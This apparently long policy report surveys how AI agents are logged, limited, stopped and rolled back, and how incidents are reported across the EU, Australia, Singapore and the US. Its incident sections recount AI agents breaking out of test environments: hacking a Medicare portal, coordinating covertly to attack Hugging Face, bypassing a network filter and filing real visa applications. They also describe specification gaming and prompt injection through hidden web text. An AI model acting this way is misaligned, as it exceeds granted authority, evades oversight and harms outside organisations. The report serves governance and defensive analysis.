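When the sub-agent buys the ticket to Lisbon, its identifier and its delegation tell the airline which agent it is and how much it may spend. Neither shows afterwards what the agent did. That takes an activity record, a log of the agent's inputs, tool calls, actions and approvals. One entry, for the 310-euro flight, might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
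|---|---|
| Time | 12 May 2026, 14:03:07 UTC |
| Agent | Second sub-agent of session 48817, with the model's name and version |
| Acting for | The traveller, through the first agent |
| Authority | One return ticket to Lisbon, up to 350 euros, until midnight |
| Input | A message from the first agent: return flight, 22 to 25 May |
| Tool call | Airline booking service, two flights, 310 euros |
| Approval | The traveller tapped "Confirm" at 14:02:41 on a screen showing price and dates |
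| Result | Ticket issued, card charged |

If the traveller wanted the following weekend, this entry helps locate the mistake. The sub-agent did as it was told, so the wrong dates came from either the first agent or the traveller, and the traveller then confirmed them.

The travel app's programmers would use the record for debugging. They want as much of the model's reasoning as they can get, and can usually delete it after a few weeks. A court or an insurer would use the same record as proof of who is responsible. It needs the grant and the approval more than the model's reasoning. It also needs to know that nobody has edited the entry, and the entry must still exist when a dispute starts, perhaps a year later. An outside supervisor, such as a regulator or a researcher, first needs permission to see the record. A regulator comparing a hundred travel apps also needs them to log the same fields.

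A company has its own reason to keep good records for debugging, because bugs drive customers away. It has much less reason to keep them in a form that would convince a court, and hardly any to let outsiders see them.

### What the visibility paper proposed

Chan, Ezell and colleagues covered all three uses in their 2024 paper on visibility but focused mainly on outsiders. Logs can help explain a single incident, and they can also reveal harm that builds up slowly over many sessions that each look harmless.

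A light log might hold only times and the names of the tools an agent used, while a heavy one holds the agent's full inputs and outputs. The paper tied the level of detail to risk, so the travel app would keep little about a search for hotels with a river view and much more about the payment.

By default the deployer holds the log, and Chan and colleagues did not settle which outsiders should have a right to which parts of it. Besides surveillance, they worried about the concentration of power. A few large deployers would hold detailed records of what very many people buy, write and ask for, which would give them power over those people and over smaller competitors. If the records go to a government, it gains the same power. They asked for more work on limiting these harms. An official who adopts logging without outside access avoids some of this danger but loses most of the benefits that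 led Chan and colleagues to propose logs.

### Rules on keeping records

The EU's AI Act, whose logging duties predate the visibility paper, has the strongest rules on records. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, follow the product once it is on the market, and monitor it in use. The Article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, where the log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who checked the result. It doesn't mention tool calls or delegation, so a recruitment agent's log might omit the sub-agent that read the applications.

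Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless another law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Six months is long enough for debugging but can be too short for someone who needs the logs as evidence. If an agent screens job applications in January and a rejected applicant hears in August that others had the same experience, the employer may already have deleted the log. Each party's duty also covers only the logs it controls. Where an employer rents the agent, the software company may hold the tool calls while the employer holds the approvals, and neither has to combine these records.

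Article 21 of the Act lets regulators see a provider's logs if they make a reasoned request. The rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the system's role in the decision, and can use data protection law to get a copy of their personal data, which may include some log entries. Researchers have no comparable access, although the EU's Digital Services Act already lets vetted researchers request data from the largest online platforms.

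These requirements apply to Annex III uses from December 2027. European law leaves the details of activity records to standards, and two are in draft. CEN and CENELEC have been working on one that covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and the international bodies ISO and IEC on another about logging alone. Neither was a harmonised standard by October 2026.

Unlike Article 12, Singapore's framework addresses agents specifically. IMDA advises organisations to log, for their own use, an agent's plans, tool calls and delegations to other agents. It suggests that they first decide what the monitoring is for, such as immediate intervention or debugging, and then prioritise high-risk activities like financial transactions.

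In the United States, the idea moved from a question to a recommendation during 2026. In February the NCCoE asked, in its concept paper on agent identity, how agents could log their actions in a tamper-proof and verifiable way. In October NIST recommended tamper-evident records in its tenets. A common way to build such a record is to store a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous entry with each new one. Anyone who later changes the 310 euros to 130 breaks every fingerprint that follows. This method exposes edits, but it doesn't help if an organisation never recorded the event or refuses to show the log.

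The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in collecting records centrally. McMullen writes in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test* that every federal agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions and reasoning, and that people and AI systems continuously audit these logs. The country aims to move half of its federal services and operations to AI within two years. McMullen, who runs a company that sells security for agents, praises the plan but argues that it also needs identity checks. The government both deploys the agents and audits them, so a resident whose tax an agent has miscalculated still depends on the state's goodwill. The state also gains a single place from which to see residents' dealings with its agents, which is close to what Chan and colleagues feared.

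### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental internal model how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. The model ran as an agent with internet access, as part of the company's training and evaluation work. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

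Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament in November, to reconstruct what followed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 am in Canberra (18 June in San Francisco) | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach internally |
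| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff find the email in a daily sweep of the inbox |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security officials learn of it |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach in New York |

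OpenAI found the Australian breach in its activity records when it reviewed what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The visibility paper called for deployers to have records of this quality, and a six-month minimum would have been long enough to preserve them. But the records went unread for up to eight weeks, and for another four weeks only OpenAI knew what they contained. The company attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports.

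Services Australia learned of the break-in only from the email, so its own logs had either not recorded it or gone unread as well. OpenAI explained that the model had used the public reporting interface to make the server carry out instructions, without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. The company offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but until then the Australians had only OpenAI's summary.

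The email said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords and keys. On 28 September the company published an apology, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), its account of the incident now included credentials among the things the model had accessed. Further investigation may explain the change, or the two texts may use "credentials" for different things. The difference matters a lot to a security team because stolen credentials have to be replaced at once.

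The reports on the other three organisations also differed. When the government made the case public, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent's visits to the institute, a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the Victorian health department appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. According to the later timeline, the agent tried to reach non-public data at the institute. OpenAI said its models had accessed systems at all three organisations but no individual medical or crime records. McMullen concludes that a government needs to hold its own records rather than rely on the vendor whose agent was involved. This is also a sales argument, but the differences between the reports support it.

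The practical harm was small. The portal held aggregate statistics, separate from individual claims, and both sides agree that the agent saw no patient's records. The small harm makes the incident a useful test of reporting rules, most of which were written with disasters in mind.

### What the Australian review recommended

The government asked its own departments and agencies, including Services Australia, for a rapid review of a disclosure failure. It published 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted all of them, but withheld the review itself. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

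Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the third recommendation, that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. The fourth is to find ways to encourage timely reports of incidents and near misses, such as protections for those who come forward. These would be modelled on Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict how officials may use information that the victim of a cyberattack shares with them.

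Despite headlines announcing that Australia would make reporting compulsory, it is only recommended until parliament passes legislation that the government plans to introduce in 2027. The recommendation is only to "consider" compulsory reporting, but ministers went further. They promised a regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that, among other things, fail to notify the government "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. National standards due by the end of 2026 are meant to set out a proper channel for notices, but how many days a company would have was still undecided, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

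Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee on AI in October, and OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a law making such reports compulsory, according to *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* in the Czech magazine Computertrends. A company that already reports stands to gain if its competitors have to report too.

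Research may have contributed to this. On 18 September, six days before the public heard about Medicare, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommended that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses, cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and try out safe harbours for early, candid reports. The Australian list, seven weeks later, includes both near misses and protection for those who report them. But aviation has used both for decades, and the Australian text cites the country's own cyber rules as its model, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the paper had any influence.

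Zaheed Kara's brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Alan Chan worked on the visibility paper, brings some of that paper's ideas into the debate on incidents. It recommends that legislators require more reliable attribution of agents and specify which data developers must preserve. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, so that somebody other than the developer would read the records. A duty to notify, as discussed in the Australian recommendations, would have brought the email forward by some weeks, but it would not by itself have given Services Australia the agent's log.

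### Whether existing reporting duties would have covered it

By August 2026 California and the EU already had incident-reporting duties, and New York had passed one.

| Law | Deadline | Latest date for a report if OpenAI knew on 12 August | Would it have covered the Medicare case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 27 August | Almost certainly not, as nobody came to harm |
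| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | 15 August | No; it takes effect on 1 January 2027, with much the same definition |
| EU, AI Act, Article 55 | Without undue delay | No fixed date | Doubtful, on both scope and definition |

California's law covers "critical safety incidents". These include theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model, when any of these leads to death or injury. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the statute sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into a health statistics portal meets none of these descriptions. According to GovAI, California officials said that even the Hugging Face attack fell short of the threshold. New York's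 definition is essentially the same, as is the one in an Illinois law that also starts in 2027. No agent breakout has yet clearly met this definition, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

The EU requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act's definition covers death and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission has said in guidelines that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that these guidelines are not binding. The voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, is more demanding and sets a five-day deadline for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach.

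A second obstacle in Europe is that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the Medicare agent was an internal model in training or evaluation. A Commission official has argued that the Act applies once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that specialists doubt the Act covers such incidents. Even if the official is right, a break-in at an Australian portal has little to do with the EU market.

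All three laws require the developer to send the report to a public authority in the developer's or the legislator's region. If any of them had applied, OpenAI would have reported to authorities in Sacramento, Albany or Brussels, but it would not have had to tell Services Australia. The public in California would not have learned much either, because the state's law exempts the reports from public-records requests and provides for an anonymised annual summary.

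The EU has nonetheless used its powers to request information from developers. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 29 August, less than a month after it gained the power to enforce these rules. The requests were legally binding, unlike the American documents of the same name, and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models in use. In October the Commission confirmed that it had requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' incidents after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Fischer and Presta call this an investigation, but Hardwareluxx notes that the Commission has found no breach and that nobody outside knows whether the letters were simple requests or formal decisions, which carry more legal weight.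 Either way, the power to demand documents from developers is the closest policy has come to the outside access that the visibility paper discussed.

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report when an AI model breaks out of its test environment. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model under test, unable to load a practice copy of a government form, had found the real one and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately. The task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a channel for reports. Because no statute backs the task force's demand, compliance depends on companies' wish to stay on good terms with the government,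 which may be strong.

NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA then published voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. These recommend monitoring the model, the software that runs it, the host machine and the network. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objects that the advice is mostly for the laboratories and offers less to the organisations their agents broke into, which weren't running any such agents. It advises potential victims to rely on logs that their own systems keep out of the agent's reach, and to check any account an agent gives of itself.

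### What developers publish

Without a right of access, outsiders depend on what companies choose to release. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Leon Staufer, Kevin Feng and colleagues published in February 2026, documents 30 prominent agents from public information and correspondence with their developers. It found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. Developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents that operated at the highest levels of autonomy. Results for the underlying model are more common, but they provide little evidence of how it behaves once it has tools and permissions. For many of the agents sold to businesses, the researchers could not tell from public information whether customers can monitor individual runs.

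The index measures what companies disclose, so a company may do more testing than the index shows. It covers only products on sale, so it would have excluded the agent in the Medicare case, which was an internal model. Feng also led the paper on levels of autonomy, and Kevin Wei, another index author, co-wrote the visibility paper. Some of the people who proposed that others should be able to see what agents do have therefore collected part of that information themselves.

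Disclosure after incidents is also limited. The security company Manifold keeps a ledger of publicly reported cases in which agents did harm that their operators had not intended. The ledger had 59 cases by 30 October 2026, with a median of 70 days between the agent's first action and disclosure, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* Only 12 per cent of the disclosures gave the exact model and version, and 24 per cent fully explained the root cause. The ledger leaves out cases that nobody has reported, so the typical delay is probably longer. A co-founder of Mitiga estimates that four large laboratories disclosed roughly 30 incidents between July and October, and that the true number is more than 80.

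All of these figures concern large companies. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, call for independent incident reporting because the new laws, New York's in particular, focus on the biggest developers. They cite researchers at the University of Toronto, who showed in June that freely available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Such an agent has no deployer who keeps a log and no developer with a duty to report. If it got into a statistics portal, the only record of its activity would be on the portal's own server.

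## Limiting, stopping and undoing what an agent does

An activity record helps people explain a mistake after an agent makes it. Other safeguards can prevent the mistake or limit its effects. Suppose one of the hotel pages the Lisbon agent reads contains hidden instructions to book twelve rooms and email a scan of the traveller's passport to a stranger.

- Limits set beforehand put some actions out of the agent's reach. The booking service accepts one room per trip, and the agent cannot open the folder that holds the passport scan.
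- The power to stop an agent applies while it is running. The traveller sees a third confirmation arrive and halts it.
- Rollback reverses an action afterwards. The travel app cancels the rooms that the agent has already booked.

Nobody can take back the email. The safeguards also depend on different people. The travel app can set limits on its own if the trip's requirements are known in advance. A person or program has to detect the problem in time to stop the agent. Cancelling the rooms requires the hotel's cooperation, and the hotel may prefer to keep the money.

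### What the papers proposed

Shavit and colleagues proposed limits for actions too dangerous to allow even with a person's consent. They also wanted users to be able to stop an agent at any time, either completely or for one category of action, for example by withdrawing its access to a bank card. Because an abrupt halt can also do harm, such as when an agent has bought flights but not yet booked a room, they asked for a fallback prepared in advance.

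Chan and colleagues' 2025 paper on infrastructure also proposed a way for outsiders to stop agents. An airline, for example, could close its separate channel for agents whatever the traveller or the travel app was doing. For cases where stopping an agent comes too late, the paper proposed rollbacks, which the OpenAI paper had mentioned only briefly.

### Limits in Singapore and at NIST

Singapore's framework covers limits on an agent's tools, autonomy and area of impact. IMDA advises organisations to give an agent only the tools and data its task requires. For example, a coding assistant that already has good documentation may not need web search. IMDA suggests limiting autonomy by having agents follow a set procedure instead of planning every step themselves. It suggests limiting the area of impact by having ways to take a malfunctioning agent offline, and by doing risky work, such as running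 code, in closed environments with little access to networks and data.

A set procedure might require the Lisbon agent to search, compare, propose and pay, in that order. This would make the agent more predictable but less useful, because it could not go back and change the flight after finding that hotels are much cheaper a day later. IMDA leaves this trade-off to each organisation, so this report classes limits in Singapore as recommended.

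IMDA's May revision added a preference for hard technical limits over written instructions, and the hidden text on the hotel page shows why. A model told never to email documents may still follow an attacker's instruction to send them, but it can't send files from a folder it has no access to. Several companies made the same argument to NIST in their comments on agent security. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Perplexity, Elastic, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum all wanted at least one fixed layer of enforcement outside the model. Two think tanks cited attacks that adapt to a model's defences and get past them more than 90 per cent of the time.

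Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, also wanted NIST to distinguish between kinds of isolation. Developers often run agents in containers, which separate programs from one another but share the core of the computer's operating system. An agent that finds a flaw in that core can get out. Cognition recommended virtual machines because each has its own core. Cognition sells a product built this way, but the technical point is sound.

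NIST's plan for limiting agents builds on SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, which included least privilege long before there were AI agents. In an August 2025 concept paper, NIST proposed a series of overlays for AI, with separate ones for single-agent and multi-agent systems. Each overlay selects the controls that apply to one kind of system and explains how to apply them.

Federal agencies must draw their controls from this catalogue, so least privilege is already required for an agent in a federal office, as it is for a payroll program. An overlay could specify what that means in practice, especially when agents work together. For example, if one agent is allowed to read salary records and another is allowed to send email, they could leak salaries by exchanging messages, even though neither could do so alone.

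### The cyber agencies' guidance

Six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, including the Australian Signals Directorate, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. According to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, the 30-page document makes over 100 recommendations and is the first guidance on agents from these five countries, which share intelligence as the Five Eyes.

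The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them "broad or unrestricted access". They also suggest looking at simpler options first, such as dropping a low-value process instead of automating it.

One of their scenarios shows why limits need maintenance. A company lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it wide access to financial systems, email and contracts, but checks these permissions only once, at launch. Other agents come to trust the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's permissions, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took these actions.

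The table applies some of the agencies' recommendations to the Lisbon trip.

| Recommendation | On the Lisbon trip |
|---|---|
| Allow only approved tools and versions | The agent can use the airline and hotel tools that the travel app has checked |
| Issue credentials just in time | The agent receives a payment credential when it is about to pay, and the credential then expires |
| Check permission at every request | The app compares each booking with the budget, even if it allowed the last one |
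| Isolate agents and deny them write access to logs | A hijacked agent cannot erase the record of the twelve rooms |
| Stop agents from changing their own privileges | The sub-agent cannot raise its own limit of 350 euros |

These recommendations are more precise than IMDA's, and engineers could build most of them with existing products. They still leave open details such as how long a credential lasts and which tools are safe, so they fall between recommended and specified. Many of these limits belong in the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. The Australian Signals Directorate has published separate guidance on harnesses, which it announced in *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses*.

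### Old security practice or new research

There is strong evidence that policy on limiting agents draws on established security practice. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out least privilege in 1975. The six agencies tell organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, because AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems". Their reading list consists of government publications, technical standards and well-known catalogues of attacks, with no papers on governing agents. In its January request for comment, NIST credited least privilege to cybersecurity best practice and used the word "novel" only for other defences, such as instruction hierarchy.

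The risk descriptions in the joint guidance draw more on AI research. The agencies warn about "specification gaming", a term from AI safety for meeting a goal as written while defeating its purpose. In their example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts. They also warn that agents may behave differently during tests or conceal a weakness they have found. Traditional security has long dealt with intruders and dishonest employees, but it had less reason to plan for a program that pursues a legitimate goal in a harmful way without anyone having subverted it.

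The governance papers had less effect on limits. The guidance does recommend restricting an agent's "action space", but the term is so common that, as in IMDA's case, it is weak evidence of borrowing. The papers were more distinctive in considering the people affected by other people's agents. Chan and colleagues, for example, wanted an airline to be able to protect itself from strangers' agents. The cyber agencies wrote mainly for organisations that build or run agents, so their guidance offers little help to a hotel that receives twelve false bookings.

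Limits on agents spread further than other ideas about governing them largely because a deployer can impose them alone, security staff already have the tools, and auditors know what to ask for. It is hard to decide what an agent needs, because people use agents for tasks they have not worked out in detail, whereas a payroll program does the same thing every month. If a travel app allows only ten large booking sites, hidden text on a small guesthouse's page can do no harm, but the app will never offer the traveller the guesthouse.

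### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI's limits on its own agents failed during a cybersecurity evaluation. The test environment should have kept the agents off the internet, according to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an Arabic news item that relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them that day.

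METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The limits had therefore failed to isolate the agents from one another as well as from the outside world.

Accounts of the motive differ. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation was scored. According to the report that Lebanon24 relays, they were looking for solutions to problems they could not solve, and OpenAI researchers blamed training that had rewarded this behaviour. On either account, the agents sought a good result in a way their developer had not intended, much as the cyber agencies had described in May. METR's explanation is more awkward for developers, because they can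 keep answers off a network but every evaluation needs some way of scoring.

The first changes to company practice were pauses in training and testing. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had suspended reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Axios reported that the company would also rewrite its safety rules. Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. At the end of August it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

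The renewed controls soon failed. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident of additional safeguards. A pause is an unusually strong limit because an agent that is not running cannot get past its controls, but the company decides when a pause begins and ends.

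### Shutdown and fallback clauses

OpenAI found out about its agents a week after the attack ended. A stop button would not have helped that week, because nobody at the company knew there was anything to stop.

Official bodies had called for ways to stop AI systems before the agent papers appeared. The European Commission included a stop button in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, and Article 14 of the final Act requires that an overseer be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state". Under Article 15, providers may use backup or fail-safe plans to make such systems robust. These provisions are close to the shutdown and fallback that Shavit and colleagues proposed for agents, although the duties do not apply yet. In the United States, NIST used its general framework for managing AI risks, published in January 2023, to ask organisations to have ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate"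 systems that do not perform as intended.

California came closest to imposing a broader shutdown requirement in the United States. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, and the law that followed in 2025, SB 53, has no such requirement.

The joint guidance applies the idea to agents in more detail. The six agencies recommend that an agent stop and consult a person by default when it is uncertain, that software automatically cut its permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and that live monitoring allow a person to interrupt a task. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre later summarised the guidance for organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the summary tells them to decide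 before deployment who can stop an agent, and says that an agent whose actions they cannot understand, monitor or contain "is not ready for deployment".

Working out what to switch off can be harder than getting the power to switch it off. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop on 14 May said isolating one computer might not contain an agent, because the agent may be using many tools and connected services. They suggested revoking the agent's credentials and basing containment on what it has authority to do. For the travel app, this means cancelling the sub-agent's payment credential as well as closing the first agent's session. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants also warned that agents may fail faster than people can respond. This is a reason to make some shutdowns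 automatic.

### The October practices for agents that break out

On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. A co-founder of Mitiga criticised the practices in December for neglecting victims. Their title refers to "Super Intelligence" because of the September order on terminology. CAISI, which helped to write the practices, had by then become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

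The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. A near miss is an event that did not go that far but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the main recommendations are these:

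- Before a run, operators give agents the least access they need, use infrastructure only once where possible, and route any permitted network traffic through a monitored gateway. They look for ways in which an agent could survive a shutdown, such as copying the model's weights or planting code that restarts it. The run begins only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.
- During the run, operators place "canaries" in the environment, which reveal an agent that has reached something outside its limits. They also test the monitors themselves, since an agent's output may contain an attack on the system that reads it.
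- When an agent breaks out, the system shuts down the affected runs automatically and pauses similar agents. Operators keep the weights, logs and refused tool calls that investigators will need, and cancel any credentials the agent obtained.
- Before restarting, operators rebuild from verified copies and confirm that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work. They can replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it.
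- Afterwards, operators notify the organisations whose systems the agent compromised, meet their legal duties to report, and voluntarily share details with the government. They inform the public where appropriate.

Operators also have to assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Least privilege is ordinarily partly a precaution in case something goes wrong, but these agencies expect agents to test the limits on their access regularly.

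The agencies want "training-safe recovery", which means recovering from an incident without reinforcing the model's behaviour or making it harder to detect next time. This has no close counterpart in ordinary incident response. A model carelessly trained on the record of its own break-in may become more likely to break in again. If the developer penalises the model whenever its written reasoning mentions the plan, the model may learn to leave the plan out. This is a clear case of AI research reaching an official text about control, though it comes from work on training models rather than from the governance papers.

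The project behind the document began before the Hugging Face attack. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for AI to become part of existing incident-response practice. Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented that passage in *AI Incident Management* at the May workshop, two months before the attack. Peter Cihon was also the contact for CAISI's request on agent security. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) traced NIST's incident-response advice from 1991 to its latest revision in 2025.

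According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, NIST credits that 2025 revision and CAISI's experience testing advanced models. But some of the content closely fits the July attack, including the advice to look for hidden communication channels, check whether similar agents took part, and notify third parties that were not the final target. The incident probably influenced the details and made publication more urgent. Drafts from before July would show how much the incident changed the guidance.

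In the National Law Review, lawyers at Epstein Becker Green call this the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on the risks of agents, but CISA and the NSA had helped write the joint guidance five months earlier. The lawyers also predict that the practices will become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, which is more plausible. They expect the new definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. One of the lawyers belongs to a NIST consortium, so she knows the process well but is not a detached observer.

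The recommendation to notify affected organisations answers part of the complaint in TechRadar about victims. The practices also recommend that operators share timelines and transcripts with the victims' security teams. If OpenAI had followed this advice in the Medicare case, Services Australia would have received more than a summary. But the practices are voluntary and explicitly not legal guidance, so a victim cannot use them to demand a transcript, a timely warning or compensation.

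The definition also leaves out some victims. If an attacker hijacks an agent with hidden text, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so the result is not primarily a control incident. The hotel with twelve false bookings suffers the same loss whether or not the agent was hijacked. An expert at BeyondTrust, which sells identity security, objected that investigators often cannot tell at first what prompted an agent. They start with an identity, a set of permissions and a log, according to Lebanon24's summary of an article the company sponsored. Ordinary cybersecurity incident rules may still cover the hijacked agent, but the victim has to know which kind of incident it faces.

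### Why rollback stayed a question

At least a dozen filers, including OpenAI, Hugging Face, Palantir and Docusign, listed question 4(b) of NIST's January request, on undoing an agent's unwanted actions, among those they answered. Wallsten and Oh Lam count monitoring with rollback among the most frequent requests. Elastic proposed a security centre that learns how agents normally behave, isolates a suspicious one and rolls back its changes before the damage spreads.

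In security, however, rollback usually means restoring a system to an earlier version. The joint guidance recommends rollback to "known-good agent behaviours", and the October practices ask operators to rebuild their own systems from verified copies. Restoring the travel app's agent in this way would not cancel the traveller's twelve hotel rooms. There is little guidance on reversing an agent's effects on other people. The six agencies list "reversibility following task execution" as a control point, but they do not explain how to achieve it.

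How much anyone can reverse depends on the action.

| What the agent did | Who could undo it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Added a private calendar entry | The traveller or the agent | Nothing |
| Deleted a database | Whoever holds a separate backup | The loss of anything added since the backup |
| Booked a hotel room | The hotel, under its cancellation terms | Perhaps a fee |
| Paid by card | The merchant or the bank | Delay, and perhaps a dispute over the loss |
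| Sent an email | Nobody, once the recipient has read it | A correction may limit the damage |
| Leaked a passport scan | Nobody | The traveller can replace the passport, but the copy stays in circulation |

Rollback rules could make the most difference to bookings and payments, which can be reversed only if another business agrees. Calendar entries need no such rules because users can delete them, and no rollback policy can undo the leak of a scan.

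That dependence on others probably explains most of the delay. Security agencies advise organisations on the systems those organisations control, and a travel app does not control a hotel's reservations. A company can quickly test its own backups, but it cannot test whether thousands of hotels will accept a cancellation. Even restoring from backups can fail, as it did at PocketOS, which kept its backups on the same volume as the data that the agent deleted.

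Merchants have reasons to refuse rollback. Chan and colleagues raised the problem of planning stock, and customers could also lie about what went wrong. A traveller who regrets buying a non-refundable ticket could claim that the agent misunderstood. The airline would need to know that an agent made the purchase, what the traveller had authorised, and whether the agent exceeded it. Those facts come from identifiers, delegation records and logs, so rollback between businesses depends on proposals that are still incomplete. Card networks can already reverse disputed payments because their contracts with banks settle what counts as evidence and who bears the loss.

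Officials have meanwhile adopted reversibility as a way to sort agents' actions. The six agencies ask organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require human approval where a mistake would have serious consequences. IMDA's triggers for approval include irreversible actions. An email service can also make a message briefly reversible by waiting some seconds before sending it, and an agent could do the same with emails and payments. A longer delay would make the agent less useful, though, and the user still has to notice the mistake before the time runs out.

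NIST may return to the subject when it updates its incident-response guide. According to MeriTalk, it is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that may cause harm. The case of the twelve hotel rooms would belong in Part B, which NIST has not yet committed to writing.

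## Liability rules and bans on full autonomy

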